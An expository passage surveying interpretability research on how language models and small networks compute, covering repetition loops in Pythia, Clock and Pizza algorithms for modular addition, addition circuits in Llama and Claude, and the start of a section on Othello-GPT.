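A model sometimes seems to produce the same output in different ways. Language models can get stuck repeating a piece of text, and Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared two ways of causing this in Pythia models. The first was to give the models the opening 50 characters of ordinary sentences and always choose the most probable next token. The 1.4-billion-parameter model fell into a loop 82% of the time. The second was to write the text of each loop twice and use that as a new prompt, and the model continued with exactly the same loop.

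After ordinary text, the model assigned high probability to the loop from the start. With the copied text, the probability was low after one copy and rose sharply after the second. Attention head 8.12 made continuing the loop more likely after ordinary text but less likely after copied text, while head 10.2 contributed substantially only after copied text.

Two other heads, 4.4 and 9.9, supported the loop in both cases. After ordinary text, they peaked only after the model had output the same text twice. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the first repetitions then act as examples to copy. If so, a loop that starts through one mechanism may continue with support from both, which would be redundancy between parts that work differently.

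The two kinds of loop also responded differently when Mahaut and Franzon let the model sample less probable tokens. When the prompt already contained several repetitions, the copied loops mostly kept the same words. Loops after ordinary text usually continued too, but with different words. The two conditions looked more alike in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters and relied heavily on the same two heads in both.

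Bayat Makou and colleagues cite this as a case of genuinely different computations, and it probably is. But they warn elsewhere against relying on the kind of evidence given here about heads. Mahaut and Franzon estimated which tokens each head's output favoured, without ablating any heads, and we would expect some differences between such different prompts. The effect of sampling is more persuasive because it concerns the model's behaviour, though it may partly reflect the difference in confidence. Ablating head 8.12 would be a more direct test. If the two kinds of loop depend on different mechanisms, ablating the head should disrupt the loops that follow ordinary text much more than the copied ones.

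## Modular addition in small networks

Nobody has a complete account of how language models do the tasks in the last two sections, which makes it hard to tell whether two parts of a model use the same method. Researchers understand small networks trained only on modular addition much better. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock face, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. One divides the sum of a and b by a number p, the modulus, and keeps the remainder. If p is 59, then 40 + 30 gives 11.

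In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the possible pairs for p = 113. The networks first memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, their accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Memorisation alone could not produce that accuracy, so the networks must have learned something more general.

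### Waves on a circle

The procedure places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. At frequency 1, counting from 0 up to p takes one trip around the circle, and at frequency 15 it takes fifteen. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and adds two angles with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

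and a similar one for the sine. Each candidate answer c then gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the whole computation as the same clock-like addition on several circles at once, since the network repeats it at several frequencies and adds up the scores. The main network of Nanda and colleagues used five frequencies, and the number across their transformers ranged from three to eight.

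A calculation with 59 numbers and frequencies 1, 15 and 22 shows why one frequency isn't enough in practice. The right answer scores 1 at each frequency, or 3 in total. The table shows how much each frequency lowers the score of a wrong answer.

| Distance from the right answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 15 | Frequency 22 | Remaining score, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.006 | 1.027 | 1.698 | 0.270 |
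| 4 steps | 0.089 | 0.006 | 1.999 | 0.906 |
| 8 steps | 0.341 | 0.023 | 0.006 | 2.630 |

Frequency 1 hardly separates the right answer from the next number. Frequency 15 separates those two well but hardly lowers the scores of answers four steps away, because four steps at that frequency make 60/59 of a turn, almost back to the start. Frequency 22 lowers the scores of both wrong answers but has the same problem at eight steps. Each frequency therefore hardly separates the right answer from the wrong answers close to it on that frequency's circle, and those wrong answers differ from one frequency to another.

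With these frequencies, the highest-scoring wrong answers are still those eight steps from the right one, and they score only 0.37 lower. Adding frequency 11, at which numbers eight steps apart are almost opposite each other, would increase the gap between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer to 1.25.

### One recipe with different settings

The groups of neurons for different frequencies carry out the same steps. If we multiply every number by 15 and take the remainder after dividing by 59, the circle for frequency 1 becomes the circle for frequency 15. But the groups are not interchangeable. In the example, replacing frequency 1 with a second copy of frequency 15 would cut the right answer's lead from 0.37 to 0.05.

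Neurons with different frequencies are not unrelated heuristics. A heuristic normally exists because some cue is useful on some kind of input, whereas a neuron's frequency seems to be largely a matter of chance. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that several frequencies compete within each neuron during training. The winner is usually one whose random starting weights happened to be large and well aligned between the neuron's input and output.

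Of the four kinds of overlap, the frequency groups are closest to coded parts, such as the remainders in a residue code. But a single remainder leaves several numbers tied, whereas a single wave gives the right answer the highest score when p is prime, though sometimes by only 0.006. One frequency would therefore be enough in a calculation without noise, making the others redundant. If we remove one of the three frequencies from the example, the right answer still leads by between 0.03 and 0.32. The extra frequencies are useful when a network's waves are only approximate.

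The neurons within one group also differ in phase, the position on the circle where each responds most strongly. In the main network of Nanda and colleagues, 44 neurons used frequency 14. According to He and colleagues, each neuron in such a group adds the correct wave plus error terms that depend on its phase. If the phases are spread evenly, these errors cancel in the sum.

Another error does not cancel, because every neuron makes it. He and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version of their network that uses every frequency, false peaks remain at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the correct one. For 40 + 30 with p = 59, these would be at 21 and 1. The correct answer still has the highest peak, but more neurons of the same design would not remove the false ones.

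Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output clearly increased the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, but removing everything else reduced it by 70%. This suggests that the network no longer relied on memorised answers, since removing them should have increased the loss.

Earlier in training, the network probably contained two overlapping methods, because the general wave procedure formed gradually while the network still had its memorised answers. Weight decay then removed most of those answers, which ended the overlap, but the network kept several frequencies of the wave procedure.

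### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the procedure above the Clock and describes a second one, the Pizza. The Clock has to multiply the sines and cosines of the two inputs, which attention can help with. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it only added the inputs with equal weight, networks still learned modular addition, but they used the Pizza instead.

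The Pizza algorithm places the two numbers on a circle and takes the midpoint between them. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies toward 2 o'clock, as does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, toward 8 o'clock. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. The network therefore has to identify which line the midpoint is on, ignoring which side of the centre it is. This requires an absolute value, which two ordinary neurons can compute together.

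The score for a candidate c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the pairs 1 and 7, and 2 and 8, have different sums but the same midpoint, so the midpoint can't be used to tell the sums apart. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but for 0 and 29 the first factor is only 0.03 at frequency 1. It is 0.83 at frequency 22, so the network can use that frequency to find the answer.

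Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by reducing a Pizza network's embeddings to a single circle. Its accuracy dropped to 32.8%, with the errors concentrated at particular values of a − b. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for a Clock network also reduced to three circles.

Although a single Pizza circle is therefore only a heuristic, a network with several circles applies the same procedure to each one, so it is not a bag of heuristics.

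The same networks also contained something closer to a special-purpose rule. Many Pizza circles had a companion circle, on which numbers from opposite sides of the main circle sat next to each other. The companion used a different formula, which gave its strongest correct signal for exactly the pairs the main circle handled badly. Early in one training run, removing a companion lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. In a fully trained network, removing all the companions lowered it only from 100% to 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that weight decay had made the companions mostly irrelevant.

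Two measurements distinguish the procedures. The first is how similarly the score responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings, which was 0.99 in a typical Pizza network and 0.33 in a typical Clock network. The second, distance irrelevance, is how little the right answer's score depends on a − b. It was 0.17 for the Pizza and 0.85 for the Clock.

Zhong and colleagues also report that one network can run several algorithms in parallel, and later work cites them for the finding that Clock and Pizza can coexist. Their direct evidence is mostly for several Pizza circles in one network. They describe mixtures of Clock and Pizza only as a possibility, noting that networks with partial attention had intermediate measurements, which could happen if some circles used the Clock and others the Pizza.

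### An approximate remainder theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza both implement a single, more abstract algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which explains why the remainders in a residue code identify a number. For addition modulo 91, the divisors would be its factors, 7 and 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and only one number belongs to both cosets.

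A prime such as 59 has no smaller divisors to use, so the exact theorem is no help. McCracken and colleagues replace cosets with *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers that are close together on one frequency's circle. Around the answer 11, the five closest numbers, counting 11 itself, are

- 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 at frequency 1
- 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19 at frequency 15
- 54, 3, 11, 19 and 27 at frequency 22.

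Only 11 is in all three sets. The network does the same thing more gradually, by adding up scores instead of excluding numbers outright. McCracken and colleagues prove that a first-layer neuron is active only on an approximate coset if its input is the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b with the same frequency.

They also prove that a network needs few frequencies. Suppose it picks m of them at random for a modulus n. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other by more than a fraction δ of its own score if

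m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 59, five frequencies are enough to give the right answer a 90% chance of leading every wrong answer by more than a tenth, and for n = 5,900, nine are enough. The number needed grows with the logarithm of n because each extra frequency reduces the chance that any particular wrong answer stays close to the right one, so a few more frequencies can offset many more wrong answers.

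To test the theory, McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and plain MLPs with one to four layers, under many training settings. When they replaced the inputs to the neurons with fitted waves, the networks stayed perfectly accurate in a large share of these settings. In the later layers of transformers, they also had to include waves in a + b. The number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve across moduli of very different sizes, for Clock networks, Pizza networks and MLPs.

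Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings are an exception. They use about n/2 frequencies, which is all there are, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. Their theorem shows that a logarithmic number of frequencies is enough, but doesn't explain why training would stop at that number.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the pure Clock does not occur naturally. They found that the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed the same disc of midpoints in both the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the inputs that neurons responded to most were also distributed very similarly in the two designs.

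In the paper's own appendix, however, the designs still differ strongly in how similar the responses to the two inputs are, with a statistical distance of 0.77, compared with 0.03 for where the neurons respond most. In the networks with ordinary attention, some first-layer neurons already contain a wave in a + b, as one would expect if attention did part of the multiplication. The two kinds of network seem to share more than Zhong and colleagues thought, but they do not work identically.

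### When are two programs the same algorithm?

Whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm also depends on what "the same algorithm" means. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no definition can both sort all programs into groups, with one algorithm per group, and match how people use the phrase.

Competent people disagree about when two procedures are the same algorithm. Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides two others. The usual modern version replaces the larger number with its remainder after division by the smaller, so 48 and 18 become 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, which gives 6. Euclid instead subtracted the smaller number repeatedly. His version is slower, but a child who cannot divide can use it. Most mathematicians call both versions Euclid's algorithm. In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Yanofsky treats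 algorithms as groups of equivalent programs and calls the choice of grouping subjective.

The answer also depends on the purpose. A program that uses another program's output can store that output, or it can save memory by recomputing each character as needed, which takes longer. Someone with limited computer memory may consider these different algorithms, while others consider the difference an implementation detail.

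Even one person with one purpose can have trouble deciding whether two algorithms are the same. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and then merging the stacks. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if a single stack holds them all. Making the stacks slightly larger hardly seems to change the algorithm, but enough such changes turn mergesort into insertion sort. If the algorithm counts as the same after each small change, then mergesort and insertion sort must also count as the same algorithm for the grouping to be consistent.

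One could build a similar chain from a Pizza network to a Clock network by converting one circle at a time. A network halfway along would place numbers on circles and add up the circles' scores, but half the circles would compute their scores by the Clock's method and half by the Pizza's. Whether to call this network's computation one algorithm or two would depend on how much the difference between the methods matters to the person asking.

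Blass and colleagues argue from examples, so they have not proved that every definition fails for every purpose. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) is more modest and gives several definitions that each capture sameness to some degree. For modular addition, using several definitions seems more sensible than insisting on one verdict.

### Could a loose description unify anything?

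If sameness comes in degrees, almost any two procedures count as the same under a vague enough description. "Combine several partial clues" describes the Clock, the Pizza and a residue code, but also two friends guessing a restaurant bill from different clues. A description that loose would be useless for deciding whether a network is a bag of heuristics.

This worry is reasonable given the history of the approximate remainder theorem. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use the exact theorem whenever the modulus had suitable factors. But the networks often learned only one frequency that fitted the theorem, alongside others that did not. The researchers then loosened their account from cosets to approximate cosets.

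The looser version still makes predictions that could fail. Neurons might have responded to numbers scattered around the circle, replacing their inputs with waves might have ruined the network's accuracy, or the number of frequencies might have grown in proportion to the modulus. The number of frequencies does grow that way in the networks without learned embeddings. The logarithmic count is therefore weaker support than the replacement tests, since it holds only for some designs, which McCracken and colleagues identified by experiment.

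Networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a different algorithm from the one used for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) relabels each number by its discrete logarithm, the power to which one must raise a fixed base to get that number. Modulo 7 with base 3, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers therefore means adding their exponents. After this relabelling, the network's embedding used only a few frequencies. The relabelling comes from the mathematics of multiplication, not from fitting the network, so it did not guarantee this result.

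The same kind of test distinguishes Clock from Pizza in at least one case. In the Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in scores on each isolated circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

The more abstract description is therefore informative, but it does not replace the finer one. A researcher needs to know whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza to predict which sums it will get wrong after losing all but one circle, because only the Pizza fails on opposite pairs. The difference hardly matters for deciding whether a network's circles share a procedure, since in both kinds of network the circles place numbers by the same rule and add their scores in the same way.

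## Addition in Llama and Claude

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, and researchers have given opposite accounts of how they do it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the models use a bag of heuristics. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) concluded that they use the Clock, an algorithm that some small networks use for modular addition. Both teams studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and neighbouring versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models, so differences between the models can't explain much of the disagreement.

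### The rules in Llama-3-8B

Nikankin and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The model treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce 158 in one step. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP blocks in the second half of the network write the answer there. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, averaged over the four basic operations. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those MLP blocks were enough to get the answers right.

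The researchers then plotted how strongly each neuron responded to different pairs of numbers. Many plots showed a simple rule about a range, a remainder or a pattern of digits, either in one of the two numbers or in the result. A program counted a neuron as following a rule if the prompts that most strongly activated it overlapped enough with the prompts the rule covered. It matched 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to at least one rule.

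For "226 − 68 =", one neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Suppose that other neurons raise the scores of even numbers, and others raise the scores of numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. The range contains 31 numbers, 16 of them even, and only 158, 168 and 178 also have the right remainder. A second range, from 140 to 165, would leave only 158. The model adds up scores instead of excluding candidates, but the effect is similar, because 158 gets the highest total score even though no single rule gives the answer.

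To test the rules, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one rule to zero and compared 100 prompts that the rule covered with 100 that it did not. For example, removing the neurons for an even first number should affect 226 − 68 more than 227 − 68. Accuracy on the matching prompts fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, and usually fell less on the others. They attribute the remaining accuracy partly to unrelated rules that still supported the answer. When they removed the neurons for many of a prompt's rules at once, accuracy fell much further. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

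These experiments show that the neurons matter and have specialised roles, but a single algorithm could produce the same results. For example, if a child who does column addition forgot that 7 + 5 is 12, only the sums that use this fact would go wrong.

The model's errors seem to come from neurons contributing weakly or imprecisely, rather than from sums that no rule covers. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model got wrong with 50 that it got right. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but the neurons added slightly less to the right answer's score.

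In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found that many of the same neurons contribute when the sum appears in a word problem or in Python code. When a model failed on a bare sum but solved the same problem in another form, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run. This corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. However, these neurons are in late layers, where the successful run has already computed the answer, so the copying may have supplied the answer itself. The result is better evidence that the model represents answers in the same format across forms than that it computes them in the same way.

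### Helices, digits and two pathways

Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how models represent numbers. They approximated the vector for a number a as a combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first term is a line, and each period T adds a circle that the numbers go around once every T steps. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the combination a helix. In GPT-J, they took the vector for one of the numbers in a sum and copied it into a run on a different sum, which raised the logit of the first sum's answer by up to 8.3. Copying only the fitted helix raised it by 7.2, while copying a polynomial fit with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.1.

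They then traced the addition through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later blocks convert it into scores for the possible answers.

This is good evidence that the sum exists as an intermediate quantity, but weaker evidence for the Clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that multiplies sines and cosines, and the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models. They also allow that a model may use the Clock together with other methods.

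Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, describe separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. They identified neurons in Llama-3-8B whose activations depended strongly on the digits in one position, and copied those activations between sums. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773, so copying the units circuit's activations from the second sum into the first should give 573. Across 200 pairs of additions, the model gave exactly the predicted number 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. Together, though, the circuits took up more than half of the MLP neurons in a typical layer.

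None of those sums required carrying. When Baeumel and colleagues copied the units circuit from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 carries a one, the probability rose most for 572, not 582. The units digit changed without the carry, so another part of the network presumably handles carries.

Researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, splits addition in another way. As Baeumel and colleagues summarise it, one pathway estimates the size of the result and another finds its last digit. For 36 + 59, the first pathway adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets a total near 92. The second uses a kind of lookup table, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

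The lookup for 6 and 9 is also active in text with no visible sum. For a citation to volume 36 of a journal that started in 1960, the model has to add 36 to 1959 to predict the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this lookup with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

A rule about remainders after division by 10, a units circuit, a last-digit pathway and a position on a circle of period 10 all carry the same information, so these accounts have more in common than their names suggest. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found counterparts of Claude's ones-digit and tens-digit components in single neurons of a Llama-3.1-8B model, and noted that Nikankin and colleagues had already found them. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether these neurons work together as one procedure.

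### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that some of them do. The paper tests Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle and might have answered by moving six places around it.

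To find where this happens, Feucht and colleagues searched for small parts of the residual stream that each carried one quantity, such as the starting month. They adjusted each part until copying it from one question to another changed the answer as expected. For example, copying the number of months from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to October.

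The researchers could change the starting month or the number of months separately just before the MLP block in layer 18, with success rates of 93% or more. Just after the block, the success rate for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, and they could copy the result instead. Weekdays and 24-hour times followed the same pattern, as did plain sums, though less clearly because the two numbers were harder to separate. The months did not form a circle at the last position until layers 22 to 25, so the model apparently did not use one for the addition.

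The researchers then copied results between tasks. When they copied the result from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model answered 14. Month questions with totals of 3 and 15 both have March as their answer, but their copied results gave 3 and 15, so the model had not yet converted the totals to months. When the researchers instead copied the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model answered February.

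Copying from months to sums produced the predicted total in over 60% of cases, including some where the answer was exactly 100 too high. Copying from sums to the other tasks worked at least 40% of the time. Feucht and colleagues had searched for the relevant parts of the stream separately in each task, so nothing in the search guaranteed that a result from one task would make sense in another. The transfer is therefore much better evidence than a similar success rate within a single task would be.

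The mistakes also suggest a procedure with separate steps. Llama answered every months question correctly when the total was 12 or less, but only 68% when it was between 13 and 24, and 31% when it was higher. "Twenty months after October" has a total of 30, which should become June. When the model got questions like this wrong, copying the result into a sum revealed the right total in 63% of interventions, so it had often added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month.

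Feucht and colleagues did not investigate how the conversion works. If Llama divided by 12 and kept the remainder, it should not become so unreliable at 25. A table learned from examples might be that unreliable, because people rarely ask about months so far ahead. Llama may therefore add with a general procedure but convert the total with something closer to heuristics.

### Twenty-eight neurons

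Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output went largely into the part of the stream that carried the result. For plain sums, they found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP block, using a cut-off they chose by eye. All the neurons that passed the cut-off for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28, except one for hours, which they left out.

The table shows the effect of setting these neurons to zero, and of setting all the *other* neurons in the block to zero. For months, weekdays and hours, it covers questions that add at most one full cycle.

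| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 neurons | Without the block's other neurons | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of numbers up to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The 28 neurons account for most of the block's contribution on these tasks. The model still does far better than chance without them, so it also gets information about the answer from elsewhere.

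Each neuron responds to sums in a repeating pattern with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes to a circle with the same period. For 6 + 8, the period-2 neurons indicate that the sum is even. The period-5 neurons add the remainders 1 and 3 to get 4, and the period-10 neurons add 6 and 8 to get the last digit, 4. The groups work in parallel, and their combined results represent 14.

Within a group, the computation looks more like a lookup table. Each neuron in this model multiplies two numbers that it computes from the residual stream. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one number depends mostly on the starting value and the other mostly on the amount to add. For example, one neuron in the period-5 group multiplies a response to starting hours that are multiples of five by a response to adding 1, 6, 11 and so on. Like a single entry in an addition table, it covers one way of getting a remainder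 of 1 when the sum is divided by 5. The outputs of the group's neurons then add as vectors, and their sum points roughly to the right place on the circle.

### Limits of the evidence for a shared module

To test whether the model uses the circles, Feucht and colleagues changed them directly. They learned how to read each circle from plain sums, then set the circles to a different total while the model answered questions about months, weekdays and hours. For "four months after March", changing the total from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked on average, but only when they made the circles ten times their natural size. It largely failed on some questions, such as "three months after January".

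Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the team's plain-language account, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. Such a large change can affect the output through routes the model normally barely uses. It also suggests that, at their natural size, the circles are only part of what later layers rely on. Copying results between tasks avoids the first problem because it uses values that occur naturally, but the copied part of the stream could carry information besides the circles.

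The evidence for weekdays is less consistent. When Feucht and colleagues copied weekday results into sums, the answers were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were 5. But moving the circles worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days, though removing the 28 neurons clearly damages its answers about weekdays.

The study also covers only one model. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that periodic number representations are widespread in language models but do not always have the geometry needed to separate remainders with a linear rule. More than one strategy is also possible for models trained from scratch on sums with single-token numbers. Finding circles in another model would therefore not alone show that it has a shared addition module.

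### Why have small circles?

Goodfire compares the circles to a residue number system. The divisors in such a system usually have no common factors, so each remainder adds new information. But all six of Llama's periods divide 100, so a position on the 100-circle determines the positions on the other five. For example, 17 on that circle implies 1 on the 2-circle, 2 on the 5-circle and 7 on the 10-circle. With perfect precision, the smaller circles would be entirely redundant.

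Goodfire calls the reason for them an open question but suggests that large circles are imprecise. An idealised calculation supports this. It assumes that each circle scores candidate answers as the Clock does, and the table shows how much each circle would then lower the score of a wrong answer.

| Distance from the right answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 | Period 50 | Period 100 |
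|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2.000 | 0.691 | 0.191 | 0.049 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| 10 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.000 | 0.691 | 0.191 |
| 100 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 2-circle separates 17 from 18 about a thousand times as strongly as the 100-circle does, but it can't separate 17 from 27. When Feucht and colleagues removed only the two period-2 neurons, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, as expected.

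The circles are therefore best described as coded parts, and they might correct errors. If the 100-circle gave 18 but the smaller circles were all consistent with a last digit of 7, the best overall match would be 17. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest looking in language models for error-correcting codes like those of grid cells, but neither they nor Feucht and colleagues show that Llama has such a code.

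The last row of the table also explains the answers that were 100 too high. The numbers 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle, so they cannot be told apart from the circles alone. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model does not need to represent hundreds when it works with months. In an ordinary sum, the hundreds have to come from something other than these six circles.

### Are remainder neurons heuristics or steps?

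A neuron that responds to results with a remainder of 4 after division by 5 fits both accounts. Nikankin and colleagues classify neurons one at a time, so they would count it as one rule and a neuron for remainder 3 as another. Feucht and colleagues look at the whole group of such neurons, which together compute the remainder for any sum. Baeumel and colleagues also suggest that some heuristic neurons are fragments of their digit circuits. In a small qualitative check, they found a neuron for even results in the units circuit and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit.

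Nikankin and colleagues knew of earlier work on periodic features in addition but considered it a partial view, because models also use many other kinds of rule. That is a fair objection to treating the circles as the whole mechanism, but it doesn't show that the remainder neurons are themselves separate heuristics.

Together, the neurons in the period-5 group give a partial answer on every input, so they do not behave like a heuristic. A remainder of 4 leaves 20 candidates below 100, which makes it a very poor guess by itself but useful in combination with the other remainders. Individual neurons in the group may well work like entries in a table, as memorised facts do in column addition, but the group as a whole is more naturally described as a step in a procedure.

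The transfer between months and sums strengthens this conclusion. An algorithm that adds first and converts afterwards has to produce an explicit 14 when it calculates that six months after August is February. A bag of heuristics could also transfer between the tasks if they shared some rules, but there would be no particular reason for those rules to produce the 14.

Other findings fit the heuristics account better. If 24% of sums still come out right without the 28 neurons, other parts of the model must support those answers. Feucht and colleagues studied only addition, so their evidence doesn't directly cover "226 − 68 =". Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. Baeumel and colleagues found that addition and subtraction shared only 9% to 20% of the top neurons in their digit circuits. Subtraction could still use a similar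 procedure in different neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the number helix matters almost as much when GPT-J subtracts 23 as when it adds, although that finding concerns the inputs rather than the subtraction itself.

Some of the rules may also come from neurons that act after the model has computed the result. The neuron for results from 150 to 180 is in layer 24, well after the layer where Llama-3.1-8B does its addition. If subtraction happens at a similar depth, this neuron may be helping to convert a finished result into the right token, as the later MLP blocks do in GPT-J. A rule of the form "if the result is between 150 and 180, favour those numbers" cannot explain how the model determined that the result was in that range.

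### The range rules that remain

Range rules are the hardest to fit into the shared module. Naganna and colleagues counted the types of rule among the neurons that Llama-3-8B uses for addition in all three forms. In bare sums, 596 neurons responded to the result's remainder and 387 to its range, and another 230 or so labels were for ranges of the numbers being added. (A neuron can have more than one label.)

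Some of these apparent range-rule neurons could be circle neurons that researchers have tested over too narrow a range. A neuron with a period of 100 can respond to one continuous stretch of numbers below 100, which looks like a range rule until researchers test numbers between 100 and 200 and the neuron responds to the corresponding stretch there. Others may be hundreds-digit neurons, like the one that responds to 900 to 999.

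The neuron for 150 to 180 doesn't fit either description well. A neuron with a period of 100, or one that responds only to the tens digit, should also respond to results from 250 to 280. A hundreds-digit neuron should respond to all results from 100 to 199. If this neuron responds only to its stated range, it combines information about hundreds and tens in a way that neither the 28 neurons nor the separate digit circuits explain. The same is true of rules about narrow ranges of a single input number.

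The model also seems to need information about size that the small circles can't provide. For weekdays, Feucht and colleagues report that it mainly uses periods of 2, 5 and 10, which can't distinguish a total of 2 from a total of 12. With Monday as 1, those totals mean Tuesday and Friday. Yet Llama gets about 90% of weekday questions right when the total is 14 or less, so it must tell such totals apart in some other way.

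The list of 28 neurons may be incomplete. When Feucht and colleagues kept only those neurons in the block, most of the new errors came from sums of two large numbers, and they suspect they missed neurons with long periods. Another possibility is a separate estimate of size, such as the line in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix or the rough pathway in Claude. The range rules might then be parts of that estimate, just as the remainder rules are parts of the circles.

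Nobody has shown that the range neurons jointly encode an estimate of size. Researchers could test this by copying only these neurons' activations from one sum to another. If the neurons do encode size jointly, the answer should move to the new range and keep its last digit. Baeumel and colleagues' hundreds circuit passes a coarse version of this test, since copying its activations usually changed only the hundreds digit. But the circuit includes many neurons without range rules, and changing the answer by whole hundreds doesn't test the narrower ranges.

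## Local rules in a model that plays Othello

The board game Othello has short, fully known rules, which makes comparing a network's local rules with a correct procedure easier than for addition in Llama. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares, starting from four discs in the centre. A new disc must enclose an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The enclosed discs then flip to the player's colour. A player without such a move misses a turn.

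### A model that sees only lists of moves

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games in which both players chose random legal moves. It has eight layers and about 25 million parameters. Given a list of moves such as C3, C4, D5, it predicts the next one. Li and colleagues gave it neither a board nor the rules. Because the training moves were random, the best it can do is give every legal move the same probability, whether or not the move helps a player win.

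The Othello model's most probable move is illegal only about once in 10,000 predictions. A stricter measure adds up the probabilities of all illegal moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that this total grows during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58.

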